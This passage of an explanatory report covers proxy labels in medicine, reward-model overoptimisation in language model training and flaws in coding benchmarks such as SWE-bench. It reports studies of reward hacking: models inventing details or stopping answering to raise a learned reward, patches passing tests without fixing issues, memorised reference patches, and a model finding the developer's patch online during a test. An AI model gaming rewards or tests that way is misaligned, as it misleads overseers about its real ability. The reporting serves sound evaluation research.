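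In a letter dated October 25, 2019, quoted by Government Technology, New York's financial and health regulators told UnitedHealth to either show that the algorithm was not racially discriminatory or stop using it.

### Studies of label choice in 2025 and 2026

Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, re-examined the case using synthetic records that Obermeyer and colleagues had released to imitate the originals. They converted the commercial score into a predicted number of chronic conditions and divided the records into groups of similar patients. The average prediction was 1.35 conditions, almost exactly the actual average of 1.36. But the prediction was 0.78 too low for a third of the records, mostly those of people with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, and too high for the healthier groups. These errors cancelled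 out in the average, so researchers who check a score against a second outcome can still miss a problem if they look only at the average.

The breakdown also separates two sources of the racial gap. The score underestimated illness in one group of patients regardless of race, and Black patients were more likely to be in that group (49% of their records, against 33% for White patients). Within the group, the score underestimated Black patients' illness by a further 0.61 conditions. Recalibrating the score for very sick patients would help with the first source but not the second.

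Modenesi and colleagues then trained two simple models on the same inputs, one to predict cost and one to predict conditions. The cost model's racial gap was 0.47 conditions larger than the other model's. It also overestimated women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's, an error that checking only for racial gaps would have missed. The model trained on conditions had no detectable gap between women and men and only a small one between Black and White patients, but it was judged on the same outcome it was trained to predict. Modenesi and colleagues acknowledge that an audit cannot detect bias in the outcome it uses, and that theirs worked only because a better outcome than cost was available.

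A 2025 study, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, compares how readily a model can learn each candidate label for Black and White patients. It reports that 1,024 records, or 3% of the data, are enough to pick the least biased label among total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions. The method could save a developer from training a full model on each label, but someone must first have thought of the alternatives and recorded them.

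*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that cost would have passed conventional tests of validity as a reliable measure, and that the label should undergo ethical review before any training. The first claim is right about tests of how well cost measures the use of care. But comparing a proxy with another measure of the same thing, separately for each group, is also an ordinary test of validity, and it is how Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem.

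### What US rules require

US anti-discrimination rules for health care focus on inputs. Section 92.210 of the federal regulations (eCFR) forbids hospitals and other covered organisations to discriminate through "patient care decision support tools". They must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age or certain other characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*, notes that the rule covers tools that determine eligibility for certain care, provided they relate to clinical decisions.

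The section does not mention labels. The algorithm in the 2019 study used age and sex, so the duty to identify and reduce risk would probably cover it. A model that used only past spending and diagnoses might have the same bias but fall outside that duty, although the general ban would still apply. In June 2026 HHS, the US health department, announced that a court had struck down the gender-identity provisions of the wider rule and that the department would continue to enforce the protections against racial discrimination.

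Violations may now be harder to prove. KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) covers a new HHS rule that ends the use of disparate impact, which treats a practice as discriminatory because of its unequal effects, without proof of intent, under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. This matters for cost labels because the algorithm never received patients' race, and its bias was visible only in its effects. Section 92.210 implements a different law, the Affordable Care Act, but relies partly on Title VI for enforcement, so it is unclear how much the new rule weakens that section.

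## Language models trained against a learned reward

The hospital programme used cost as a label, and training stopped once the algorithm predicted it well. Developers of language models optimise for a proxy more heavily. They train a model for hundreds or thousands of steps to raise its proxy score, which changes the answers it gives.

The proxy is usually a reward model, which learns from people's comparisons between pairs of answers to the same question. It gives each answer a score *r*, and training adjusts the scores to fit the comparisons under the rule

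probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

A one-point lead therefore means a 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring answer. Developers can use the scores in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, and training changes its weights so that high-scoring ones become more likely.

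### A gold model in place of people

Asking people to judge answers throughout training is expensive, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. The gold model chose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those choices. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored its answers with both the proxy and the gold model.

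The proxy scores kept rising, but the gold scores rose and then fell. One question was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest. Out of 100, it scored a description of a tornado full of sharp debris highest, at nearly four times the sponge's score, but the gold model scored the tornado well below the sponge. The rise and fall is clear only in averages over many questions, because results for single questions are erratic. Out of 30,000 answers to the riddle, the proxy scored a pothole highest, and its gold score was slightly higher than the sponge's.

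### Where the curve peaks

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by how far the model had moved from its starting point, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x))

Here Q(x) is the probability that the starting model gives answer *x*, P(x) is the probability after optimisation, and the sum covers all possible answers. KL is zero if the probabilities haven't changed, and it grows as the model favours answers it used to give rarely. If a model used to give two answers equally often and now always gives the first, its KL is log 2, or 0.69.

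For best-of-n, they calculated KL as log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this formula gives only an upper bound. The bound is close to the true KL when the model is unlikely to write the same answer twice, as with long texts. For a model with only two equally likely answers, the true KL never exceeds 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as *n* increases.

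With *d* as the square root of KL and the starting score set to zero, these curves fitted the gold scores:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constant α sets the early gain, and β sets how strongly further optimisation reduces it. The best-of-n curve, αd − βd², peaks at d = α/(2β), where the score is α²/(4β). The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

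With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2, where the score is 1.

| Answers to choose from | KL | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The gain would disappear at d = 4, which would take about 24 million answers. Best-of-*n* overoptimises slowly because KL grows only with the logarithm of *n*. In reinforcement learning without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. But reinforcement learning also needed far more KL to reach its peak, so the same KL does not mean the same amount of optimisation in both methods.

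Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using results for up to 1,000 answers, and the curve then accurately predicted the results for up to 60,000.

The selection calculation with normally distributed errors cannot produce such a fall, because the true score in that calculation always rises with the measured score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation produces answers outside the range on which the proxy was trained.

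### What moved the peak

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. In the example above, halving β would double both the distance to the peak and its height. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but repeating the same comparisons four times did not improve it.

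The size of the language model mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it started from a higher score, but both peaked at almost the same KL.

The gold model made these measurements affordable, but it was itself a reward model and an imperfect stand-in for human preferences. If it shared an error with the proxies, such as scoring confident answers too high, answers that exploited the error would still get high gold scores, and people's satisfaction might peak earlier than the gold score. The gold model could also score the strange answers that heavy optimisation produces too low, in which case part of the measured fall would not be real. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not cover mismatches between the labels and what people want.

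### When a penalty on KL fails

Most developers try to limit overoptimisation by subtracting a multiple of KL from the reward. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as the most popular safeguard in 2026. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had a similar effect to stopping training early. At any given KL, it raised the proxy score but not the gold score.

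Kwa and colleagues proved that a KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors have a heavy tail. Suppose the chance of an error larger than *t* in the starting model's answers is 1/t³. Errors above a million then have a probability of 10^−18. If training raises that probability to one in 100,000, the average reward rises by at least 10, but the KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.0003. Nearly all the answers are as good or bad as before, so the reward has risen without real improvement. If training instead favors even larger and rarer errors, it can produce the same gain with even less KL divergence.

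The theorem requires the reward to be heavy-tailed under the starting model, and its conclusion about quality also requires true quality to be light-tailed. It proves that such a model exists but doesn't show that training will find it. If the error and true quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper bound, then weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit, which matches the result for selection.

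Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found mostly light ones. They also searched for text that one of the models, Starling 7B, would score unusually highly. The best text they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would give a KL divergence of 13.35, yet it would raise the average reward by only 0.026. A wider search might find worse cases.

Light tails alone do not prevent overoptimisation, since Gao and colleagues observed it despite them. Kwa and colleagues think this is likely because a reward model's errors are not independent of answer quality, and the answers it overrates most may also tend to be bad ones.

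Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose replacing KL with Rényi divergence, which puts more weight on answers that have become many times more likely. In the example above, KL is 0.0003, while a common version of Rényi divergence (order 2) is 18.4. They prove that limiting this divergence also limits the reward for a broad class of heavy-tailed errors, though the open reward models did not clearly have such errors.

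### Does the curve hold for newer models?

The rise and fall has appeared in several other settings. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced it with OPT, a family of open models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning also fits methods that learn directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found that accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose and then fell as best-of-n chose from more answers. The problems have known solutions, so accuracy could be measured without a gold model.

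*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives three other shapes that an imperfect reward can produce: steady improvement, immediate decline, and a decline followed by a recovery. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model which overrates every answer by the same amount does no harm in best-of-n sampling, because it still ranks the answers correctly.

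In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (October 2026), Wang, Du and colleagues trained small Qwen and Llama models (1 to 2 billion parameters) against reward models built from the same two families. They used two larger reward models to supply the gold score. After 600 steps, between 41% and 66% of the rise in the proxy score had no matching rise in the gold score. But the gold score mostly levelled off, ending no more than 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. The researchers attribute the plateau to the KL penalty, which fits the earlier finding that the penalty works like stopping training early.

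Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied a newer kind of reward, in which a language model judges each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that question. They trained Qwen models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on medical questions, and also trained the smallest on science questions. GPT-4o-mini served as a weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. Every 25 training steps, they had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 check the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met.

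With the weak judge, the share of new credits that all three checkers rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. The weak judge often gave credit when an answer met only half of a criterion. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end of training. A better judge delayed the peak, much as a larger proxy did in the 2022 experiment.

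### Models that stop answering

A reward can also rise because a model stops doing the task. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on yes-or-no legal questions. Their hand-written reward formula counted citations, legal terms and words but ignored whether the answer was right. On 320 test questions, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, because the share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%.

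Sahoo and Shenk describe the missing answers as strategic abstention and prove that, under certain assumptions, never answering is an optimal response to such a reward. Their training logs suggest a simpler explanation, that the length limit may have cut the answers off. The model had to put its answer last and could write at most 256 tokens (pieces of words). The reward favoured longer text, so responses grew until they hit that limit. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they cannot tell the two explanations apart without a higher limit.

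The study also provides little evidence about lost ability, because the model was already at chance level before training. Afterwards, 65.7% of the answers it did give were right, compared with 55.6% before, but it gave only about 35 answers.

Wang and colleagues provide better evidence that a learned reward can encourage abstention. They asked their models 300 ordinary factual questions and 300 questions about nonexistent studies, laws, towns and other things.

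| Language model | Reward model | Factual questions unanswered | Factual questions right | Invented details about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None | 10% | 41% | 83% |
| Llama | None | 21% | 35% | 95% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 10% | 35% | 97% |
| Llama | Qwen | 10% | 30% | 100% |
| Qwen | Llama | 67% | 21% | 17% |
| Llama | Llama | 98% | 2% | 30% |

Neither reward model could check facts. The Qwen reward model scored invented details above honest uncertainty even before this training, and models trained against it invented more. The Llama reward model gave higher scores to signs of diligence, such as lists of resources, and models trained against it explained how to look up an answer instead of giving one. Someone who tested only for invented details would conclude that the Llama reward model had made both models more honest.

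### Which remedies worked

More data for the reward model helped again. When Wang and colleagues chose the best of 64 answers, the share of the proxy's gain that the gold score did not match fell from 42% with 5,000 training comparisons to 17% with 80,000.

Collecting new comparisons during training also helps, but each extra round helps less. If a model covers the same total distance *d* in *k* rounds, with a new reward model for each, Gao and colleagues' curve predicts an extra gain of βd log *k*. Going from one round to two would add as much as going from two to four. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports diminishing gains from retraining. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a reward model that learned only from numerical scores was overoptimised within 200 steps of every update. A reward model that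 also learned from written feedback was more robust.

The evidence on combining several reward models is mixed. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found no overoptimisation in best-of-n when it used the lowest of several scores or marked answers down when the scores disagreed. Reinforcement learning also needed a small KL penalty to prevent overoptimisation. Wang and colleagues used the lower score from two reward models of different families and got worse answers than with a single reward model. Combining models removes only the errors they do not share, and neither of Wang's two models could check facts.

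Wang and colleagues also tested occasional audits, in which the gold score replaced the proxy score and the model received a penalty if the proxy score was too far above the gold score. They made the penalty larger when audits were rarer, so that the penalty multiplied by the chance of an audit stayed constant. Two other language models then judged how often the model's answers after training were better than its answers before training.

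| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| No audits | 66.6% |
| Random audits of 2% of answers, large fine | 67.2% |
| Random audits of 20%, small fine | 71.4% |
| Audits where two reward models disagreed | 73.1% |
| Penalty for length | 60.4% |
| Lower of two reward models' scores | 61.4% |

Frequent audits with small penalties worked better than rare audits with large ones, partly because rare, large penalties make training erratic. Audits aimed at disagreements had the highest win rate but were no more efficient per audit than random ones. Developers would also need a trustworthy gold score, which in practice means paying people to check a sample or having a stronger model do it.

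Two other methods change how the reward is calculated. *From Curiosity to Caution* lowers the scores of answers that the reward model may be misjudging. Accuracy on the school mathematics problems then kept improving as the number of answers grew. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) ignores a random 30% to 50% of a rubric's criteria at each step. This raised a stronger judge's scores by up to 3% on one benchmark and 7% on another.

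### When the reward model also gives the grade

All these studies could detect overoptimisation because they graded the answers with something other than the reward being optimised. If Wang and colleagues had also used the proxy for the final grade, they would have reported gains 1.7 to 2.9 times as large as those they measured with the gold models.

Using one reward model both to train a language model and to evaluate it resembles giving a diagnostic model the result of the test that defines the illness. The language model does not receive its score as an input when it answers, but training has fitted it to the rule used to grade it. Like the clinic's held-out test, a test on new questions does not reveal the problem. The circularity is only partial, because reward models capture some of an answer's real quality.

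Mahmoud and colleagues showed that the definition of success can reverse a comparison even when the graders are excellent. They asked GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to compare the medical model trained with the strong judge with the same model before training. The graders preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't.

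The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Training made the answers more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. The graders applied the rubric well, so replacing them would not have exposed the problem, but comparing answers without the rubric did. That comparison is also imperfect, because it relies on language models' overall impressions.

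### Judges related to the models they grade

A grader can inflate a model's score even if the grader played no part in training the model. Developers often train a "student" model on answers written by a stronger model, then use a language model to judge the student. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is named after the inflation in the student's score that arises when the judge is related to the model that wrote the training answers.

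They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, trained separate student models on each set of answers, and asked all three original models to judge contests between the students. For two competing students, the leakage score compares the judgments of the two models whose answers they were trained on. It measures how far each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. Suppose GPT-4o gives its student 60% of the wins against Gemini's student, while Gemini gives the same student 40%. The average is 50%, so GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. Gemini's figure for its own student is also 20% above the average, so the leakage score is 20%.

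With students built on Mistral 7B, the score was 23.6% for the pair GPT-4o and Gemini, and 16.4% for the pair Llama and Gemini. Li and colleagues then varied how the judge was related to the model that wrote the training answers.

| Relationship | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
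| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, so deliberate favouritism is an unlikely explanation. Style seems to matter more, because the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to remove their style. The way the student learned also mattered, as students that learned from a judge's choices between pairs of answers had a score of only 5.2%.

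GPT-4o and Llama were an exception, with scores close to zero. Because the score compares the judges only with each other, this could mean either that neither favoured its own student or that the two shared a taste and overrated both students equally. Only human ratings can distinguish these cases. In a separate test against human judgements, adjusting GPT-4's verdicts with a set of extra examples reduced its bias towards related students from 17.8 to 7.3 points, while telling it to avoid bias did not help.

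Wang and colleagues tested the effect of family alone by training all their reward models on the same mixture of answers from three model families. The reward models still scored their own family's answers 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations too high relative to other families' reward models. But optimising against a related reward model did not widen the gap between proxy and gold scores any faster than optimising against an unrelated one. The family bonus behaved like a constant error, which does not change which answer best-of-n selects. A reward model with this bonus could still rank several answers from one model fairly, but it would give that model an unearned advantage over a competitor from another family.

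## Coding benchmarks in which passing the tests counts as solving the task

Developers can often grade code without a reward model, by running it and checking what it does. SWE-bench is the best-known benchmark that works this way. Each task starts from an issue (a bug report or change request) posted on the code-sharing site GitHub for one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the issue and the project's code and writes a patch, which is a set of edits to that code. A developer had already resolved the issue with another patch, called the reference patch, and the tests that came with it are used to grade the model's patch.

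OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two groups of tests. Some fail on the old code and should pass once a patch resolves the issue. The others already pass and check that the patch has not broken anything else. The rule is

solved = yes if every test in both groups passes, otherwise no

The tests define the label, as the ten answers did in the autism data, but the model is not given the tests, so it cannot recompute the label from them. Its score can still be too high if the tests miss errors, if the reference patch was in its training data, or if training taught it to pass tests at the expense of other qualities. The score can also be too low because some tests reject correct patches.

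The original SWE-bench, from 2023, had 2,294 tasks, some with unfair tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a smaller set to fix this. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the tasks, and OpenAI kept 500.

### Patches that maintainers would reject

A patch becomes part of an open-source project only when a maintainer, one of the people who run the project, merges it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used the maintainer's decision as a second outcome measure, much as Obermeyer and colleagues used chronic conditions.

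METR's *Research Update* (2025) covers 18 tasks from two large projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the original developers' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's researchers reviewed 15 of its patches, four of which had passed the tests, and judged none ready to merge. Of those four, one did not do what the issue asked, three had poor documentation, and all lacked adequate tests of their own. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch ready to merge, about a third of the time the original work took. The sample is tiny, and both projects have stricter standards than most software projects.

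For a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed patches for 95 tasks by four Claude models and GPT-5, all released between mid-2024 and September 2025, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. About 56% of the models' patches passed the tests, and the share that also satisfied a maintainer was 35 percentage points lower.

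However, maintainers are not consistent. They accepted only 68% of 47 human patches that the same projects had already merged. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, which narrowed the gap to 24 points. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass the tests. Because the sample is small, the true acceptance rate for human patches could plausibly be from 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between roughly 18 and 30 points.

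Some rejections were for style or for ignoring a project's conventions, which may not matter to someone who just needs a bug fixed. Others were for breaking code elsewhere or failing to resolve the issue. METR also asked how close each patch was to being mergeable and counted those rated above 80%, as about 85% of the human patches were. On this measure, the models' scores were again roughly half their test scores, so minor objections probably do not explain most of the gap.

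The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise a patch after review. The study therefore measures how often a first draft is ready to use, and METR does not treat the gap as a limit on what the models could do. The oldest model passed the tests on 30 of the 95 tasks and the newest on 63. The maintainers' acceptance rate also rose, though apparently more slowly.

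### Tests that miss errors

Maintainers judge quality as well as correctness. Two other studies looked only for patches that behave wrongly.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examined 877 patches from three coding tools that had passed SWE-bench's tests. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original developer changed. When the researchers also ran each project's other tests, 7.8% of the patches failed. They then had a language model write tests to reveal differences in behavior between each tool's patch and the reference patch, and found differences for 29.6% of the patches.

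A patch that gives a different result is not always wrong, so the researchers inspected 77 of these patches. They found 22 certainly wrong and four correct, but could not tell whether the other 51 were correct. They estimate that 11% of all the passing patches were wrong. The tools were credited with solving about 58% of the tasks on average, so the wrong patches inflated their scores by about 6 percentage points. If all the undecided patches were also wrong, about 30% of the passing patches would be wrong.

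In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests and got a figure within that range. GPT-5 first wrote tests for the parts of the code that the reference patch affects. It then wrote deliberately faulty patches that the tests accepted, and added tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 (20%) of the 11,041 previously passing patches from the 30 leading systems. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, 47 contained faulty logic and 35 fixed the main case but missed others.

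Earlier attempts had found less. *UTBoost* (2025) added tests and fixed the program that reads their results, which exposed 169 wrongly accepted patches in SWE-bench Verified and changed about a quarter of the rankings. But the added tests caught only 105 of the 11,041 patches that Yu and colleagues collected.

Stricter tests can also be unfair. In one task, the reference patch converts a database password to text before passing it on. Twenty-five patches omitted the conversion and passed, because the original test used a password that was already text. Yu and colleagues count these patches as wrong, although the issue did not mention other kinds of password. They inspected the new tests and found that those for 53 of the 500 tasks required details specific to the reference patch. After correcting those tests, they found an average fall of 14.6 points across the 30 systems. Without the 53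 tasks, the average fall was 11.2 points.

Harder tasks do not necessarily have better tests. On a sample from SWE-bench Pro, a more difficult successor, the same method lowered scores by 16.5 points.

### Solutions seen in training

SWE-bench uses public code, so models may have read the reference patches during training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the reference patch or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only its ID.

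GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible from the description alone. This is a better clue to how much memory raised its score than its ability to recite a patch, which does not show the size of the effect. In one task, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that was not specifically requested in the issue, but GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced it. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, but this is only a rough guide to the inflation, because the model may have guessed some requirements and memory may also have helped with easier tasks.

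Knowledge of a library's later versions can be useful to a programmer, but it inflates a benchmark score when the task is supposed to represent a problem nobody has solved yet.

Ofir Press, a co-author of SWE-bench, rejects the argument that public data make such benchmarks invalid. Press (2026) argues that models do not memorise the answers, because scores start near zero. This is a good reply to the claim that exposure alone produces high scores, since the patches were public before the benchmark existed. It is a weaker reply to OpenAI's evidence that later models recall some of the patches.

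Developers have since added warnings to their own results. According to *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026), OpenAI noted evidence of memorisation on SWE-bench Pro when it launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and Anthropic reported that its checks flagged some problems in three versions of SWE-bench.

A model can also find the answer during the test. METR excluded several of its 2025 runs because Claude had found the developer's patch on GitHub. Cutting off internet access prevents this, but a model may still have learned the answer in training.

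### Training towards passing

Developers often use similar tests as the training reward, in place of a reward model's score. They call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* recommends the format of ProgramBench, a benchmark Meta released in May 2026, for this purpose because developers can use its many tests to reward partial progress. In ProgramBench, a model gets a program it can run but not read, and must write new code that behaves the same way. An AI agent wrote the tests, and a task counts as solved only if every test passes.

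METR suggests that training with test rewards may improve what tests can check more than it improves documentation or readability. Yu and colleagues make a similar argument about the incomplete fixes they found. Both explanations are plausible, but neither study compared models trained with and without test rewards, and human programmers also write patches that pass the tests but miss unusual cases. A model that can access the tests may also learn to tamper with them, though hiding the tests makes this harder.

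Cognition, a company that sells coding agents, made SWE-2 from Kimi K3 by further reinforcement learning. *Introducing SWE-2* (Cognition, 2026) reports that SWE-2 scored 4.5 points higher than Kimi K3 on two benchmarks and 5.8 higher on two others. One of the larger gains was on FrontierCode, which also grades the quality of the code. If the training had taught SWE-2 only to pass tests, that gain should have been smaller. But Cognition also makes FrontierCode, so its training may have favoured the qualities that FrontierCode rewards.

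### Tests that reject correct patches

OpenAI also audited 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, mostly of two kinds:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded a particular way of writing the solution. One test imported a function by a name that the issue never mentioned, so a correct patch that used another name failed.
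- In 18.8%, the tests checked for something the description had left out. One reference patch resolved three issues, for example, but the task described only one of them.

OpenAI chose tasks that its model often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. That share is 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500. This is still more than the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI, a research organisation, had estimated earlier, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". An audit of failures also tends to find tests that are too strict, because models are more likely to pass tasks whose tests are too weak.

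METR found much less of this error. The maintainers in its study reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and would have accepted a patch for only one task. The two results are compatible because OpenAI checked whether the tests could reject a correct patch, while METR checked whether they had rejected one, and a model can write a bad patch for a task that also has bad tests. METR's sample is also small enough that the true share of tasks with a wrongly rejected patch could be nearly 20%.

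Weak tests raise scores and strict tests lower them, but there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel. Strict tests also increase the advantage of memorisation. A model that has memorised the reference patch can use the function name the test requires, while a model that solves the problem independently may choose a different name and fail.

### The two reversals of 2026

In February 2026, when the highest score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, OpenAI stopped reporting results on it. The company said that gains no longer reflected meaningful improvements in real-world software development and increasingly reflected models' exposure to the benchmark during training. OpenAI found that many of the remaining failures came from faulty tasks, which supports its decision to stop, but it did not measure how much of the earlier progress was due to exposure.

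OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that scores on Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated review with a final human check found 200 of those tasks broken, and a separate review by engineers found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

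If that is right, only about 70% of the tasks are sound, so a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests, which an incomplete patch can pass, can explain some of those passes. The engineers named them as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. But unless the model also solved nearly every sound task, it must have guessed or remembered some unstated requirements.

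Ganhotra criticises OpenAI for not publishing its verdict on each task in either audit. Without those verdicts, other researchers cannot recalculate scores using only the sound tasks. Ganhotra proposes that every leaderboard publish its audit results and a second score for any cleaner subset, and that companies do the same for their internal benchmarks. Private tasks are less likely to appear in training data, but outsiders cannot check them. For example, OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on an internal coding benchmark without describing how it had chosen or checked the tasks.

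### Newer benchmarks and evidence of real gains

Several successors change what counts as solving a task. In Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*, an AI agent writes tests to fit each submitted solution. This should reject fewer correct patches, but it makes the score depend on that agent. FrontierCode adds maintainers' judgement. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source developers built tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that hidden tests and a maintainer's rubric together grade each patch, including on whether it follows the project's conventions.

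Cognition, whose own model appears in the rankings, reports 81% fewer false positives (bad patches that pass) on FrontierCode than on SWE-bench Pro. Its *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks and stricter criteria in October. A patch that fails an essential criterion scores zero, and other patches earn points for each part of the rubric they satisfy, so the scores below are not percentages of tasks solved.

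| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, scores 49.1% on version 2.0, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026).

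The six models in the table are within 8 points of one another on the older version but spread over 22 points on the newer one. Cognition's SWE-2 fell the most, as one would expect if its training had suited the older version especially well. But three models from other companies fell by 19 to 23 points, so the larger tasks may be too hard for all but the strongest models. New tasks as difficult as those in version 1.1 would help to distinguish between these explanations.

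There is also good evidence that models have improved. The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026) reported in June that Claude Opus 4.8 led the benchmark's main set with 34.3% and Kimi K2.6 scored 16%. By the autumn, their successors Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3 had reached 54.6% and 44.2% on version 1.1. The two versions differ, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but both included maintainers' criteria in the grade.

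*AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes FrontierCS 2, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley. Its makers took the code released with 48 computer science papers and deleted the part that implemented each paper's main contribution. An AI agent then had five hours, without internet access, to write a replacement that worked better than the original. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 of the 48 tasks and GPT-6 Astra on 22. The models may well have seen the published code in training, but reproducing it from memory would not have counted as success, because it would only have equalled the original.
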